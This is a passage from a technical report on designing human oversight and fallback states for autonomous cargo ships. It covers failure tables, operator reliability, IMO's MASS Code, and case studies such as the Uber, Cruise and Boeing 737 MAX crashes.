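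Operators can also be confused when the link to the ship is lost. Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's decision software ashore to show the operator an estimate of what the ship is doing during a short outage. This could help, but if the simulation is convincing, the operator could mistake it for live data. When the link drops, the screen should change its appearance and show the time since last contact, and the controls should be visibly disabled.

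### When the recommended action is wrong

Recommended actions save time, but operators may follow them without checking. Researchers call this automation bias. It can cause errors of commission (doing something wrong because the system advised it) and errors of omission (failing to act because the system gave no prompt). A review by Mosier and Skitka, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, found automation bias in experienced operators as well as untrained ones.

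In the air traffic experiment, the automation proposed a manoeuvre and carried it out after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. In the scenarios with a position error, three of every four proposals were wrong. Participants often accepted the wrong ones, and only three of the 16 participants rejected nearly all of them. Being able to link shaded areas to aircraft improved diagnosis but did not significantly increase correct rejections.

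Participants often accepted a proposal as a quick way to get manual control of the aircraft, then changed its course themselves, so not all of this was misplaced trust. An ROC display should therefore have separate buttons for "carry out", "reject" and "take control". Operators would then not have to approve a manoeuvre they disagree with, and the records would be more useful for measuring how often they follow bad advice.

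Drivers in the experiment never received wrong advice, but where they looked hinted at the problem. When braking was necessary, drivers with the arrow looked straight ahead more than drivers with vibration alone at one point shortly after the alert. They may have been checking the next lane less, or the arrow may have held their attention. Since the carpet produced about the same success rate as the arrow, designers can probably get most of the benefit by showing the available space first and making any recommendation less prominent.

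Showing the space is only a partial remedy, because the display will leave a heading unshaded if the AI has missed the boat that blocks it. The live camera picture could also mark every vessel the AI has taken into account. In good visibility, an operator who checks the picture can then spot an unmarked boat.

Designers should also decide when the display will make no recommendation. If the cameras and radar disagree, or the situation matches none of the known types, the screen could first show "Cause unknown", the raw pictures, the state of the engines and steering, and the time until the ship acts on its own. This would be more work for the operator, but they wouldn't start with a wrong explanation they had to discard.

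## How is every foreseen failure matched to a response and a safe state?

Somebody has to decide in advance what the ship will do if nobody intervenes. Otherwise, a display can't show it. The usual tool is a table with a row for each failure. Each row records how the system detects the failure, who responds and how, how much time is available and how much the response needs, what happens if nobody responds, and what state the ship ends up in.

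The record that accompanies a ship's certificate under IMO's MASS Code includes a shorter version, with one column for the conditions that trigger each fallback state and another for the predefined response. This version has no column for time, so a designer could fill it in without noticing that a response would come too late.

### Finding the failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s, starts from the parts of a system. For each part, a team lists the ways it can fail, what each failure would do to the ship and how anyone would notice it. A radar can go dead, for example, or freeze and keep showing the same picture. Many teams score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A dead radar might score 6 × 4 × 1 = 24 and a frozen one 9 × 2 × 8 = 144, so the frozen radar needs more attention even though freezing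 is less likely. The product is only a rough guide, because a rare failure that would sink the ship can score lower than a common nuisance.

A team can use FMEA on an opaque AI because a failure mode describes an output. A boat detector can miss a boat, report one that isn't there, put it in the wrong place, mistake its type or answer too late. The team can list these failures without knowing anything about the network's parameters. Estimating how often each one happens is much harder and requires testing.

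Accidents can also happen when every part works as its makers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, is better at finding these because it starts from the accidents to prevent and from who controls what. IMO refers designers to the handbook that Leveson and John Thomas published in 2018. The method has four steps:

1. Name the losses and the hazards that lead to them, such as a collision and coming too close to another vessel.
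2. Draw the control structure. The operator instructs the AI, the AI commands the engine and rudder, and information flows back to both.
3. Work out when each command would be dangerous.
4. Look for ways in which that could happen.

For example, a ship's AI can create danger by failing to give the command to slow down when fog arrives, giving it while a ferry is relying on the ship to hold its speed, giving it too late, or canceling it before the fog has cleared. The AI might fail to give the command because it has handed speed control to the operator, who thinks the AI still has it. Nothing has broken in this case, so a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would probably miss it.

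STPA does not estimate likelihoods, so a team needs both methods. IMO also expects the risk assessment to cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as well as single failures.

### Five failures on the cargo ship

The table below is a first draft for the cargo ship with an operator ashore. Rows that involve another vessel use the 27-knot encounter, and the remaining figures are invented. The last two columns assume that the operator doesn't respond.

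| Failure | Detection | Who responds, and how | Time available | Time needed | If nobody responds | State reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras degraded by fog | Visibility is 6 nautical miles and falling | Operator takes over the lookout on radar and reduces speed | 23 minutes | 5 minutes | Ship slows, then holds position | Stationary in open water |
| One of two radars lost | No new picture for 10 seconds | Operator checks traffic on the other radar and chooses a manoeuvre | 340 seconds | 300 seconds | Ship turns away from traffic, then holds position | Stationary in open water |
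| Link lost | No message from shore for 30 seconds | Operator reconnects and takes over | 607 seconds | No upper limit | Nothing planned | Unsafe |
| Traffic too dense | More than three vessels within 6 nautical miles | Operator navigates | 473 seconds | 600 seconds | Ship turns away from traffic, then holds position | Uncertain: there may be no clear water |
| Engine about to shut down | Low oil pressure; the engine stops 30 seconds later | Operator decides whether to keep it running | 30 seconds | 300 seconds | Engine stops | Adrift |

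Heavy traffic shortens the time available and lengthens the time needed. The figure of 473 seconds in the traffic row is based on the ship having to start its turn 2 nautical miles from the other vessel instead of 1.

The fog row passes, and the radar row barely passes. The fog row is written for a gradual loss of visibility. A fog bank that suddenly blinds the cameras needs a separate row, in which the ship slows down immediately and then calls the operator.

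A fallback takes time to carry out, which leaves the operator less time to respond. In the 27-knot encounter, suppose the cargo ship takes eight minutes to stop from 12 knots, slowing steadily. It travels 0.8 nautical miles in that time and the oncoming ship travels 2, so to finish a mile apart, they must be 3.8 miles apart when the cargo ship starts to slow. If stopping is the only fallback, the time available to the operator drops from 607 seconds to 233, and an operator who needs 300 is too late. A turn takes much less time, which is why the table has the ship turn first. The designers then have to authorize the AI in advance to leave its one-mile corridor during a fallback.

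### Rows without enough time

If a response takes longer than the time available, the designers have to provide more time, make the response faster or assign it to the automation.

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path properly. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. The alert to the safety driver sounded 0.2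 seconds before the impact.

Nobody could have responded to that alert, since even the fastest group average in the research on drivers' takeover times was 0.69 seconds. The Board named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But that driver would have reacted to seeing a person in the road, not to the alert. The design also had no adequate fallback. Uber's software did not brake hard once it calculated that a collision was unavoidable, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off while that software was driving.

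On the cargo ship, three rows need work.

**Link lost.** The automation has to respond to this failure because the operator cannot reach the ship. The ship could switch to a second link after 30 seconds and continue on its approved route for up to 20 minutes, then head for a holding area that the route plan lists for that part of the voyage. If it reaches any other handover limit during those 20 minutes, it should immediately start the fallback for that limit. IMO expects the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure, which makes losing the link less likely but still possible. If a security breach caused the loss, the ship should stay in its fallback state until secure communication returns, even if someone is already sending it commands.

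When **traffic is too dense**, the operator needs 600 seconds. If the ship uses radar and AIS to count vessels within 10 nautical miles instead of 6, the time available grows from 473 seconds to 1,007. However, the ship will call for help more often, and small boats without AIS may still appear late. The route plan could also schedule an operator for waters that are usually crowded.

An operator overseeing six ships cannot make a good decision when an alert comes 30 seconds before an engine shuts down. Designers can trigger the alert at an earlier sign of trouble, such as a low oil level, which may give the operator hours to respond. They can also have the operator choose, before the ship approaches a coast, which protective shutdowns the automation should delay there and for how long, so that the automation can act on that choice without waiting for the operator.

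Every remaining row that relies on the operator also relies on the link, so even the rows that pass need an entry for no response. Other combinations of failures are harder to cover, because twenty failures make 190 pairs and a team can't analyse all of them in detail. It can start with pairs that share a cause, such as a power fault that disables the radar, the link and the steering together.

### *Viking Sky* and the engine row

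*Viking Sky* had most of what this row requires, but the parts were not linked to each other. The low-oil alarms came at least four and a half hours before the trouble that afternoon. According to Porathe, a generator began to shed load at 13:37 because of low oil pressure, and the first shutdown came at 13:45, 13 minutes before the blackout. An engine crew with a prepared response would have had time to add oil, and the bridge might have had time to turn away from the coast.

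The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's final report, published in 2024 after Porathe wrote, found that the blackout was caused by too little lubricating oil in the tanks of all the running generators, combined with the ship's movement in rough seas. One of the four generators was already out of service when the ship left Tromsø. After the blackout, it took 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors running with enough power to move the ship slowly ahead. The engineers had not practised recovering from this situation.

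The protective shutdowns left the ship adrift near a coast, with the wind blowing towards the shore. The same shortage of oil affected all the generators, so an analysis that treated them as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of a total blackout.

Porathe suggests giving the operator a "defer engine shutdown" option, with the oil pressure and cylinder temperatures still on the screen. Under a similar principle already in SOLAS, automation that is about to slow or stop a ship's propulsion should warn the officer on watch in time to assess the situation, and give them a chance to intervene unless intervening would soon destroy the machinery. That exception could easily apply to an engine without oil.

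Delaying the shutdown would also have been risky. The crew could restart the generators because they still worked. Engines that had run dry for another ten minutes might have carried the ship to safety, or they might have seized and been impossible to restart. The row should therefore limit the delay, but it is better to act on the oil level while there is still time.

### Fallback states in the MASS Code

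Under section 8.4 of the MASS Code, a ship may have several fallback states for different failures. The fallback response covers entering a state, staying in it safely and recovering from it, and all of this should be testable. While the ship recovers, the response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. The ship should be able to alert its crew and remote operators when it is entering or already in a fallback state.

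If the risk assessment calls for it, IMO expects a ship to have at least two independent fallback states ready throughout normal operation. Holding position and sailing slowly into the wind both need the engine, so they do not count as two independent states when the engine may fail.

A ship that is outside its operational envelope (OE) and not in a fallback state may be in what the Code calls an *unsafe state*, where it could directly cause an accident if nobody corrects the problem. The link row in the draft table ended in an unsafe state because nobody had planned a response. Under section 8.5, a ship that goes beyond a predefined fallback state should activate a contingency plan. If the anchor drags, for example, the plan might be to call a tug and warn nearby traffic.

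(The Code is not quite consistent about these terms. Paragraph 9.6.2 describes operating at a reduced performance level as a fallback state, although section 8.3 calls it a degraded state as long as the ship is still within its OE. Designers should use the distinction in section 8.3, since a ship that can safely continue on one radar has no need to stop.)

### Why no single state is always safe

A lift can usually stop and wait for a technician. For a ship, each fallback state depends on working equipment and suitable surroundings:

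| Fallback state | What it needs | When it is a bad choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold position | Engine, steering and a reliable position | In a busy traffic lane |
| Anchor | Fairly shallow water and a seabed that holds | Over cables, or in a storm close to shore |
| Sail slowly into the wind | Engine, steering and open water | In dense traffic |
| Drift and show warning signals | Plenty of room downwind | Off a lee shore |
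| Continue to sheltered water | Navigation and propulsion | When the ship cannot detect other vessels |

*Viking Sky* dropped both anchors and kept drifting. In mid-ocean, the water is too deep to anchor, but drifting may be tolerable for a long time. A ship 30 nautical miles from the nearest coast, drifting towards it at 2 knots, would reach it in 15 hours. From 3 nautical miles, it would take 90 minutes. The table therefore needs different fallback entries for different parts of the voyage.

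Stopping also doesn't make other vessels responsible for avoiding the ship. The IMO states that an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships, so one that stops in a traffic lane may create a problem for other vessels.

An automated insulin pump for type 1 diabetes shows how to choose a fallback when stopping is dangerous. Software adjusts the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. If the sensor fails, the pump can't safely keep giving the last dose, which may have been large because the wearer had just eaten. Stopping isn't safe for long either, since several hours without insulin can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G therefore switches to a fixed rate based on the wearer's recent insulin use. After 90 minutes without usable readings, it returns to manual mode, which uses rates the wearer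 or clinician programmed beforehand.

The preset rate works well as a fallback because it doesn't need the failed sensor, is roughly what an ordinary pump would deliver, and can continue while the wearer sleeps. But if the wearer's glucose is already falling after exercise, even the preset rate may be too much, so the pump also has to alert them to check their glucose another way.

### The last-resort state

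Rødseth's 2018 paper describes two levels of fallback, following guidelines from the classification society DNV GL. In a minimum risk condition, some of the ship's systems still work and the ship may be able to recover, but it may only be able to stay there for a limited time. A last-resort state has to last until outside help arrives. Formally, s is a last-resort state if

next(s, e) = s, for every event e

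Here next(s, e) is the state that follows state s when event e happens. The ship stays in s, whatever events occur, until a human intervenes. Suitable actions are very simple, such as dropping anchor or shutting down propulsion. Rødseth acknowledges that some cases may need a different definition.

The formula makes more sense as a rule for the automation than as a literal requirement for the ship. No real ship could meet it literally, since an anchored ship can drag its anchor or be hit by another ship, and Rødseth also says that no state is completely safe against every external force. As a rule, it means that once the automation has dropped anchor, it should not start the engine because a sensor has come back or its diagnosis of the fault has changed. This makes the ship predictable for rescuers, who may be about to climb aboard, but it also means the automation won't correct a bad choice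 of last resort.

The ship's physical safety then depends on a comparison like the one for operators:

time the last-resort state stays tolerable > time until help arrives

The time until help arrives is easy to underestimate. In *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) ran an exercise on a small automated ferry in central Stockholm, with a simulated remote operations centre and professional rescuers. The fire service estimated that a boat would take about 15 minutes to reach the ferry, or up to 45 if its crews were busy. In one part of the exercise, the operator lost control of the ferry after a simulated battery fire, and it drifted towards an object. The operator anchored the ferry remotely, and the fire crew towed it.

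In the exercise, the anchoring command still worked after the operator had lost control of the ferry, but in a real emergency the same fault might disable both. IMO expects anchoring arrangements to work autonomously or remotely in a fallback state. The participants also wanted simple physical controls on board, such as a pin or lever to release the anchor. One firefighter doubted that everyone would be comfortable using a computer screen on an unfamiliar vessel, even with instructions. This was a single exercise in good weather with one operator, but the problem is likely to be worse on a cargo ship far from shore.

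### When the driver of a car does not respond

Car regulators have gone further than IMO in specifying what happens when a person doesn't respond. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, now at speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a *transition demand*, which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before beginning a *minimum risk manoeuvre*: it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

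At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking. For the regulation's time limit to work when the driver never responds, the car must still be able to drive itself for 19 seconds and 524 metres. When an event is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there.

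The ten seconds don't always apply. After a severe failure, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, and if a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. These cases have separate rows in the table, which assign the response to the automation because a human has no time to act. The regulation also allows for slow drivers, which a plain ten-second handover would not, because the car is still in control when the ten seconds run out. But the car may then stop in a motorway lane, which is also dangerous.

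UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 cover automated driving more broadly. The UN's vehicle forum adopted both texts in June 2026, but Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027, six months after the notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a Global Technical Regulation takes effect only through each country's own rules.

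The new rules mostly rely on the manufacturer's own case that its system is safe, rather than on one deadline for every car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports the negotiators' explanation that the drafts depend more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the draft global regulation. For example, the draft says the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. A June amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), concerns the description of how a system responds to failures, including by fallback operation, redundancy or removing automated functions.

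This approach suits vehicles that have no driver to respond within ten seconds, and it allows different fallbacks for a bus and a delivery robot. It also depends much more on the quality of the manufacturer's table and on the people who check it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an April 2026 comment by the engineering association SAE, the draft required no report when a vehicle reached its fallback state but stopped in an unsafe place, and it did not define an unsafe place. Manufacturers could therefore count a stop on a railway crossing as a successful fallback.

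### A fallback for the wrong failure

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and reported in January 2024 that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The planned response to a side impact was to pull over out of traffic, so the taxi moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

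Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact because it clears the road. The software carried out that response correctly, but it had used the wrong row of the table, and a remote operator had no time to correct it. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise recalled its fleet of 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash.

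Better classification would help, but designers should also consider what each response would do if the classification were wrong. Staying put after a minor side impact blocks a lane for a while, whereas pulling over with a person under the car can kill them. When the software can't rule out a person under the car, it should stay put, even if minor side impacts are far more common. It should move only with positive evidence that the space around and beneath the car is clear, or if staying is clearly worse, as on a railway crossing.

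An unexplained thud against the cargo ship's hull could be a log or a small boat. If the automation wrongly classifies it as a log and continues, people could be left in the water near the propeller. In open water with no traffic close by, the ship should stop its propeller and call the operator, because a needless stop delays the ship by only a few minutes. Half a mile off a lee shore, stopping the propeller could put the ship on the rocks, so the row for that case needs a different response.

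## How can designers show that the human response will work in practice?

An entry such as "operator takes over" in a failure table assumes that the operator will do the right thing in time. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, needs an estimate of how often that assumption will be wrong, and evidence for the estimate.

### How much credit an operator can earn

The process industries usually make this estimate with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). A team estimates how often something will go wrong, then multiplies this frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Suppose the cargo ship reaches a handover limit once a week. If the operator fails in one case in 10 and the automatic fallback in one in 100, both will fail about once every 19 years. The team compares this frequency with a target and adds or improves layers if it is too high.

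According to HSE's *Control systems*, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action 10% of the time. The figure may fall to 1% at best if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking that they work.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, leads to a similar limit. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance written by Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group after the 2005 Buncefield fuel depot explosion, applies it to alarms. If an alarm comes through the plant's ordinary control system, a company may claim that the alarm and the operator together reduce the risk by a factor of ten at most. To claim more, the company has to treat the alarm and the operator as a safety instrumented system, as HSE's *Operator Response within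 Instrumented Safety Functions* explains, and meet the standard's requirements for one.

Designers can claim even the factor of ten only if the whole layer, from the sensor to the valve that the operator closes, has enough time to work and doesn't depend on whatever has already failed. If a tank is overflowing because its gauge is stuck, an alarm from that gauge doesn't count as protection. Similarly, if the cargo ship's steering gear jams, neither the operator's turn nor the automatic one counts.

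*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists cases in which the regulator would not accept a claim for an operator as an independent layer. One is an operator with other demands on their time, which is a particular problem for remote operations centres. On a strict reading, a centre could claim no credit for an operator with six ships. It could argue for some credit by including waiting time in the failure probability, but it couldn't simply use the standard 10%.

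The 1% figure is even harder to justify. For safety-related alarms, HSE cites EEMUA's advice that the written response should be "simple, obvious and invariant". Pressing a button to stop the ship could meet this description, but choosing a route past an oncoming ship and several fishing boats could not.

When HSE reviewed early analyses done after Buncefield, it found that companies had been too optimistic about human error and had counted the benefit of the same person's work more than once. Chambers adds that claims often covered detecting the hazard but not responding to it.

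### Being late and being wrong

An operator may run out of time, or may respond in time but misunderstand the situation or do the wrong thing. These failures need different remedies. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at a task, can treat them separately. In IDHEAS-ECA, the method that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, developed for its own risk assessments, the probability of human error is

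1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

P_t is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. P_c is the probability of a failure in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams. To estimate P_c, an analyst breaks the response into critical tasks, works out how each could fail, and considers 20 factors that affect performance. These include interruptions, fatigue, unfamiliar situations and how transparent the system is to its users. An analyst can therefore still assess a response that involves an opaque AI, but the opacity may increase the estimated error rate.

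Suppose P_c is 10% on the cargo ship. With the response times in the earlier lognormal example, P_t is 12% if the operator has two minutes, and the total is about 21%. With five minutes, P_t is 0.4% and the total is just over 10%. Allowing ten minutes barely changes the total, because almost all the remaining failures are mistakes. At that point, a better display or more training is worth more than an earlier alert. (This is slightly too tidy, since time pressure is also one of the 20 factors, so extra time may prevent some mistakes.)

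With six ships, about one call in ten came too late because the operator was busy, so P_t is 10% and the total rises to 19%. Even an operator who never made a mistake would only just reach the usual factor of ten.

The NRC's error rates draw on a database of human error from various sources, and the agency plans to update them with simulator results. An ROC that borrows these rates would still have to show that the rates suit its own operators. Chambers also warns that concentrating on the numbers can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent errors, and that analysts who never leave their desks may not know how operators do the job.

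### When the ship misses the problem

The weekly example assumed that the ship always detects that it has reached a limit. Suppose instead that 2% of limit crossings go undetected, the operator fails in 10% of the rest, and the fallback fails in 1% of the cases that the operator doesn't resolve. If the fallback depends on the same detector as the alert, the probability of total failure is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%

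Missed detection accounts for 95% of this. With one crossing a week, everything fails about once a year instead of once every 19 years. The other vessel would often keep clear, but designers shouldn't rely on that in the safety case without evidence.

Now suppose the fallback also has its own detector, which misses 2% of crossings independently of the first. When the first detector misses a crossing, the fallback works if the second detects it and the manoeuvre succeeds, so it fails with a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. The total is

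0.02 × 0.0298 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0016, or about 0.16%

The table shows how this compares with other changes.

| Fallback's detector | Operator fails | Total failure | At one crossing a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the alert's | 10% | 2.1% | Once a year |
| Same as the alert's | 1% | 2.0% | Once a year |
| Its own, independent | 10% | 0.16% | Once in 12 years |
| Its own, independent | 1% | 0.07% | Once in 28 years |
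| Its own, but misses half of what the first misses | 10% | 1.1% | Once in 21 months |

When the operator and the fallback rely on the same detector, making the operator ten times more reliable barely reduces failures. The same improvement more than halves them once the fallback has an independent detector, so designers should usually add that detector before paying for a lot more training.

The last row is probably closer to what a ship would achieve if it used radar to back up its cameras, since both tend to miss small wooden boats. A second detector also adds false alarms, each of which could make the ship stop or turn unnecessarily. The designers have to include those manoeuvres in the risk assessment too.

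### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of basing a safety assessment on a human response that nobody has tested realistically. The system, MCAS, was conventional software, not AI, and its makers knew what rules it followed. But they were wrong about how pilots would respond when it acted on bad data.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes MCAS, which Boeing added because the aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. It operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

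Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. To assess the hazard, it had pilots fly a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it immediately and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Partly because of them, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so an optimistic assumption about pilots can weaken the other protections.

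Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. A false sensor reading could also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and trigger alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. Boeing did not test how pilots would respond to all of this at once.

Three crews had to respond to it in flight:

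- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots countered several nose-down movements before switching off the motor. They switched it back on, the problem returned, and they switched it off again and landed safely.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 movements but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.
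- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people died.

The first crew showed that the procedure could work. But none of the three crews started it when the stabiliser first moved, and their responses differed. The NTSB, working from preliminary accident reports, concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots.

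In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, on the 737 MAX and other airliners, and to change designs, procedures or training where necessary. It also recommended that the FAA notify foreign regulators, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and build those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to develop standards for tools that help pilots see which action comes first when several alerts sound, and then to require their installation. The FAA and industry had noted in a joint study in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a given design. HeraldNet reported a suggestion that tests include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

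For the cargo ship, a test of the "one radar lost" row should disable the radar instead of just playing the alarm. The lost radar might also cause missing tracks, disagreement with the cameras, a precautionary change of speed and an alert from another ship with the same fault. An operator who responds well to the alarm alone may do much worse when all of these happen at once.

### Testing with real operators

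The nuclear industry has a formal version of such a test. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing human-factors work on control rooms, calls it integrated system validation. Crews similar to those who will run the plant work through normal operations and failures in a realistic simulator. They must not have helped design the control room. Evaluators judge the equipment, software, procedures and people together, against criteria they set in advance. This can reveal problems that testing each part separately would miss, such as a good alarm that refers to a procedure nobody can find quickly.

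Paragraph 9.12.2 of the MASS Code is less detailed. IMO expects remote operators to be actively involved in validation in "real-case scenarios" before the system gets its certificates, but the paragraph doesn't specify how many operators, which scenarios or what counts as a pass. The general benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship, but Rødseth's 2018 paper points out that nobody knows how many accidents crews prevent on today's ships. That makes it hard to derive a pass mark from accident statistics.

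A useful test has to surprise operators, because they will watch for trouble if they know a scenario is about to start. It would be more realistic to have them work ordinary, mostly quiet shifts with several simulated ships, and to send the important alert at a time they can't predict, or on some shifts not at all. Only the response to the first important alert on each shift should count, because after that the operator will be expecting another.

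This makes each result hard to obtain, and many results are needed to show that failures are rare. The table shows how many independent surprise calls are needed to be 95% confident that operators fail no more often than claimed.

| Claimed failure rate | Calls needed with no failures | Calls needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

An ROC could probably manage 29 shifts, but 299 would be very difficult. Validation can therefore support the usual factor of ten, but a factor of 100 would depend largely on other evidence. Even the smaller test is hard to pass. Operators who fail 5% of the time, half the claimed rate, would get through 29 calls without a failure only 23% of the time. Repeated calls to the same few people also provide less evidence than the table implies, because those people may share the same training or misunderstanding.

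Simulators are good for testing responses to failures that would be too dangerous to create at sea, and they can present the same failure to every operator. But the operators know that nobody is in danger, and the simulated ship fails only in ways that somebody has programmed. If the simulator shows the AI perfect pictures of other vessels, the test will also leave out the detection errors that make supervision difficult.

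Trials at sea can fill some of these gaps. IMO allows provisional certificates while full-scale testing continues, once the individual systems have passed their tests and the authority has accepted any simulation results. These certificates cover a specified period and area. The ship should have extra protection during the tests, such as operating differently from the final design. For example, the cargo ship could sail with officers on the bridge while the ROC practises taking over. This is safer, but operators may behave differently when they know that someone else will catch their mistakes.

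### What defined limits do for testing

Defined limits make it manageable to test both the AI and the operator. Rødseth's 2018 paper describes the traditional division, in which equipment must pass technical tests and crews must show they are competent. Regulators relied on the crew's flexibility to handle situations that the equipment tests left out. When software takes over part of the crew's job, it must be tested on those situations too, and there are far too many combinations of traffic, weather and faults to try them all. Random simulation helps, but it may still produce too few rare encounters for statistically meaningful results.

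A limit such as "at most three other vessels within 6 nautical miles" removes many of these combinations from the AI's test. Testers can also use it to identify what the operator will have to deal with. If the ship can call the operator for only a dozen defined reasons, they can test each one just outside the limit, with the operator as busy as the rules allow. They have no such list to work through when a ship may need help at any moment for reasons that nobody has defined.

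Situations outside the AI's limits go to the human operator, so even if the AI passes its test easily, the operator's test may be much harder. The operator's scenarios should therefore include harder cases than a radar failure on an empty sea.

Showing that the human response will work also involves limits on the operator's workload. Under paragraph 6.4.2 of the MASS Code, if a change to the initial assumptions alters how the ship will operate, the relevant part of the risk assessment must be repeated. Adding a second ship to an ROC approved for one may therefore reopen the approval, even if neither ship's software has changed. By the earlier estimate for waiting calls, about one call in 30 would come too late with two ships and one in ten with six, so results from one ship are weak evidence of how well an operator would respond with six.

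### Correcting the assumptions in service

Rødseth and colleagues expect real response times to depend on operating procedures, so an ROC should replace their indicative figures with its own records. For each call, it should log when the alert sounded, how long the call waited, when the operator took control and whether the first action was right. IMO expects logs to be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote control and automated decisions, but the minimum storage period it requires is only 30 days. An ROC should keep response records for much longer, because the slow responses that matter most are rare.

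If the designers assumed the lognormal response times used earlier, they would expect one or two responses in 400 calls to take longer than five minutes. If the log shows 12 such responses, the rate is about eight times what they assumed, and the ROC should increase T_MR without waiting for an accident. In the 27-knot encounter, each minute added to T_MR moves the handover limit out by 0.45 nautical miles.

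People take longer when they aren't in a hurry, so the ROC should compare calls with similar deadlines. The alert log also leaves out problems that the ship never detected, so the ROC still needs the comparison with AIS, and trials with small boats, to estimate that 2%.

Some important alarms may not sound for years, so the ROC has to test the response to them deliberately. Engineers already test equipment this way. Chambers explains that they estimate a device's average probability of failure by multiplying its rate of hidden dangerous failures by half the time between tests. A sensor that fails this way once in 50 years and is tested every year will be out of action about 1% of the time. There is no equally simple formula for an operator whose skills fade, and Chambers considers it difficult to establish whether operators stay as reliable as originally estimated.

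The Buncefield guidance recommends developing a test for people equivalent to the functional test for equipment. An ROC could occasionally add a simulated ship to an operator's desk and have it call without notice. The operator would first have to hand over one of the real ships so that the drill doesn't delay the response to a real alarm.

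## What protects people when a failure is unforeseen or too fast for a human?

The approach described so far depends on two conditions that are not always met. Designers have to be able to list the failures, because they can't write a handover limit for one they haven't thought of. Every failure assigned to the operator also has to leave enough time for a person to respond.

### Failures that nobody listed

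If designers anticipated a rare failure, the operator can fall back on a procedure or an automatic control. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that the operator otherwise has to improvise. They consider it technically infeasible to design out unanticipated events, which they call the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They cite reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, in which people made the errors that led to accidents when they faced situations the designers had not foreseen.

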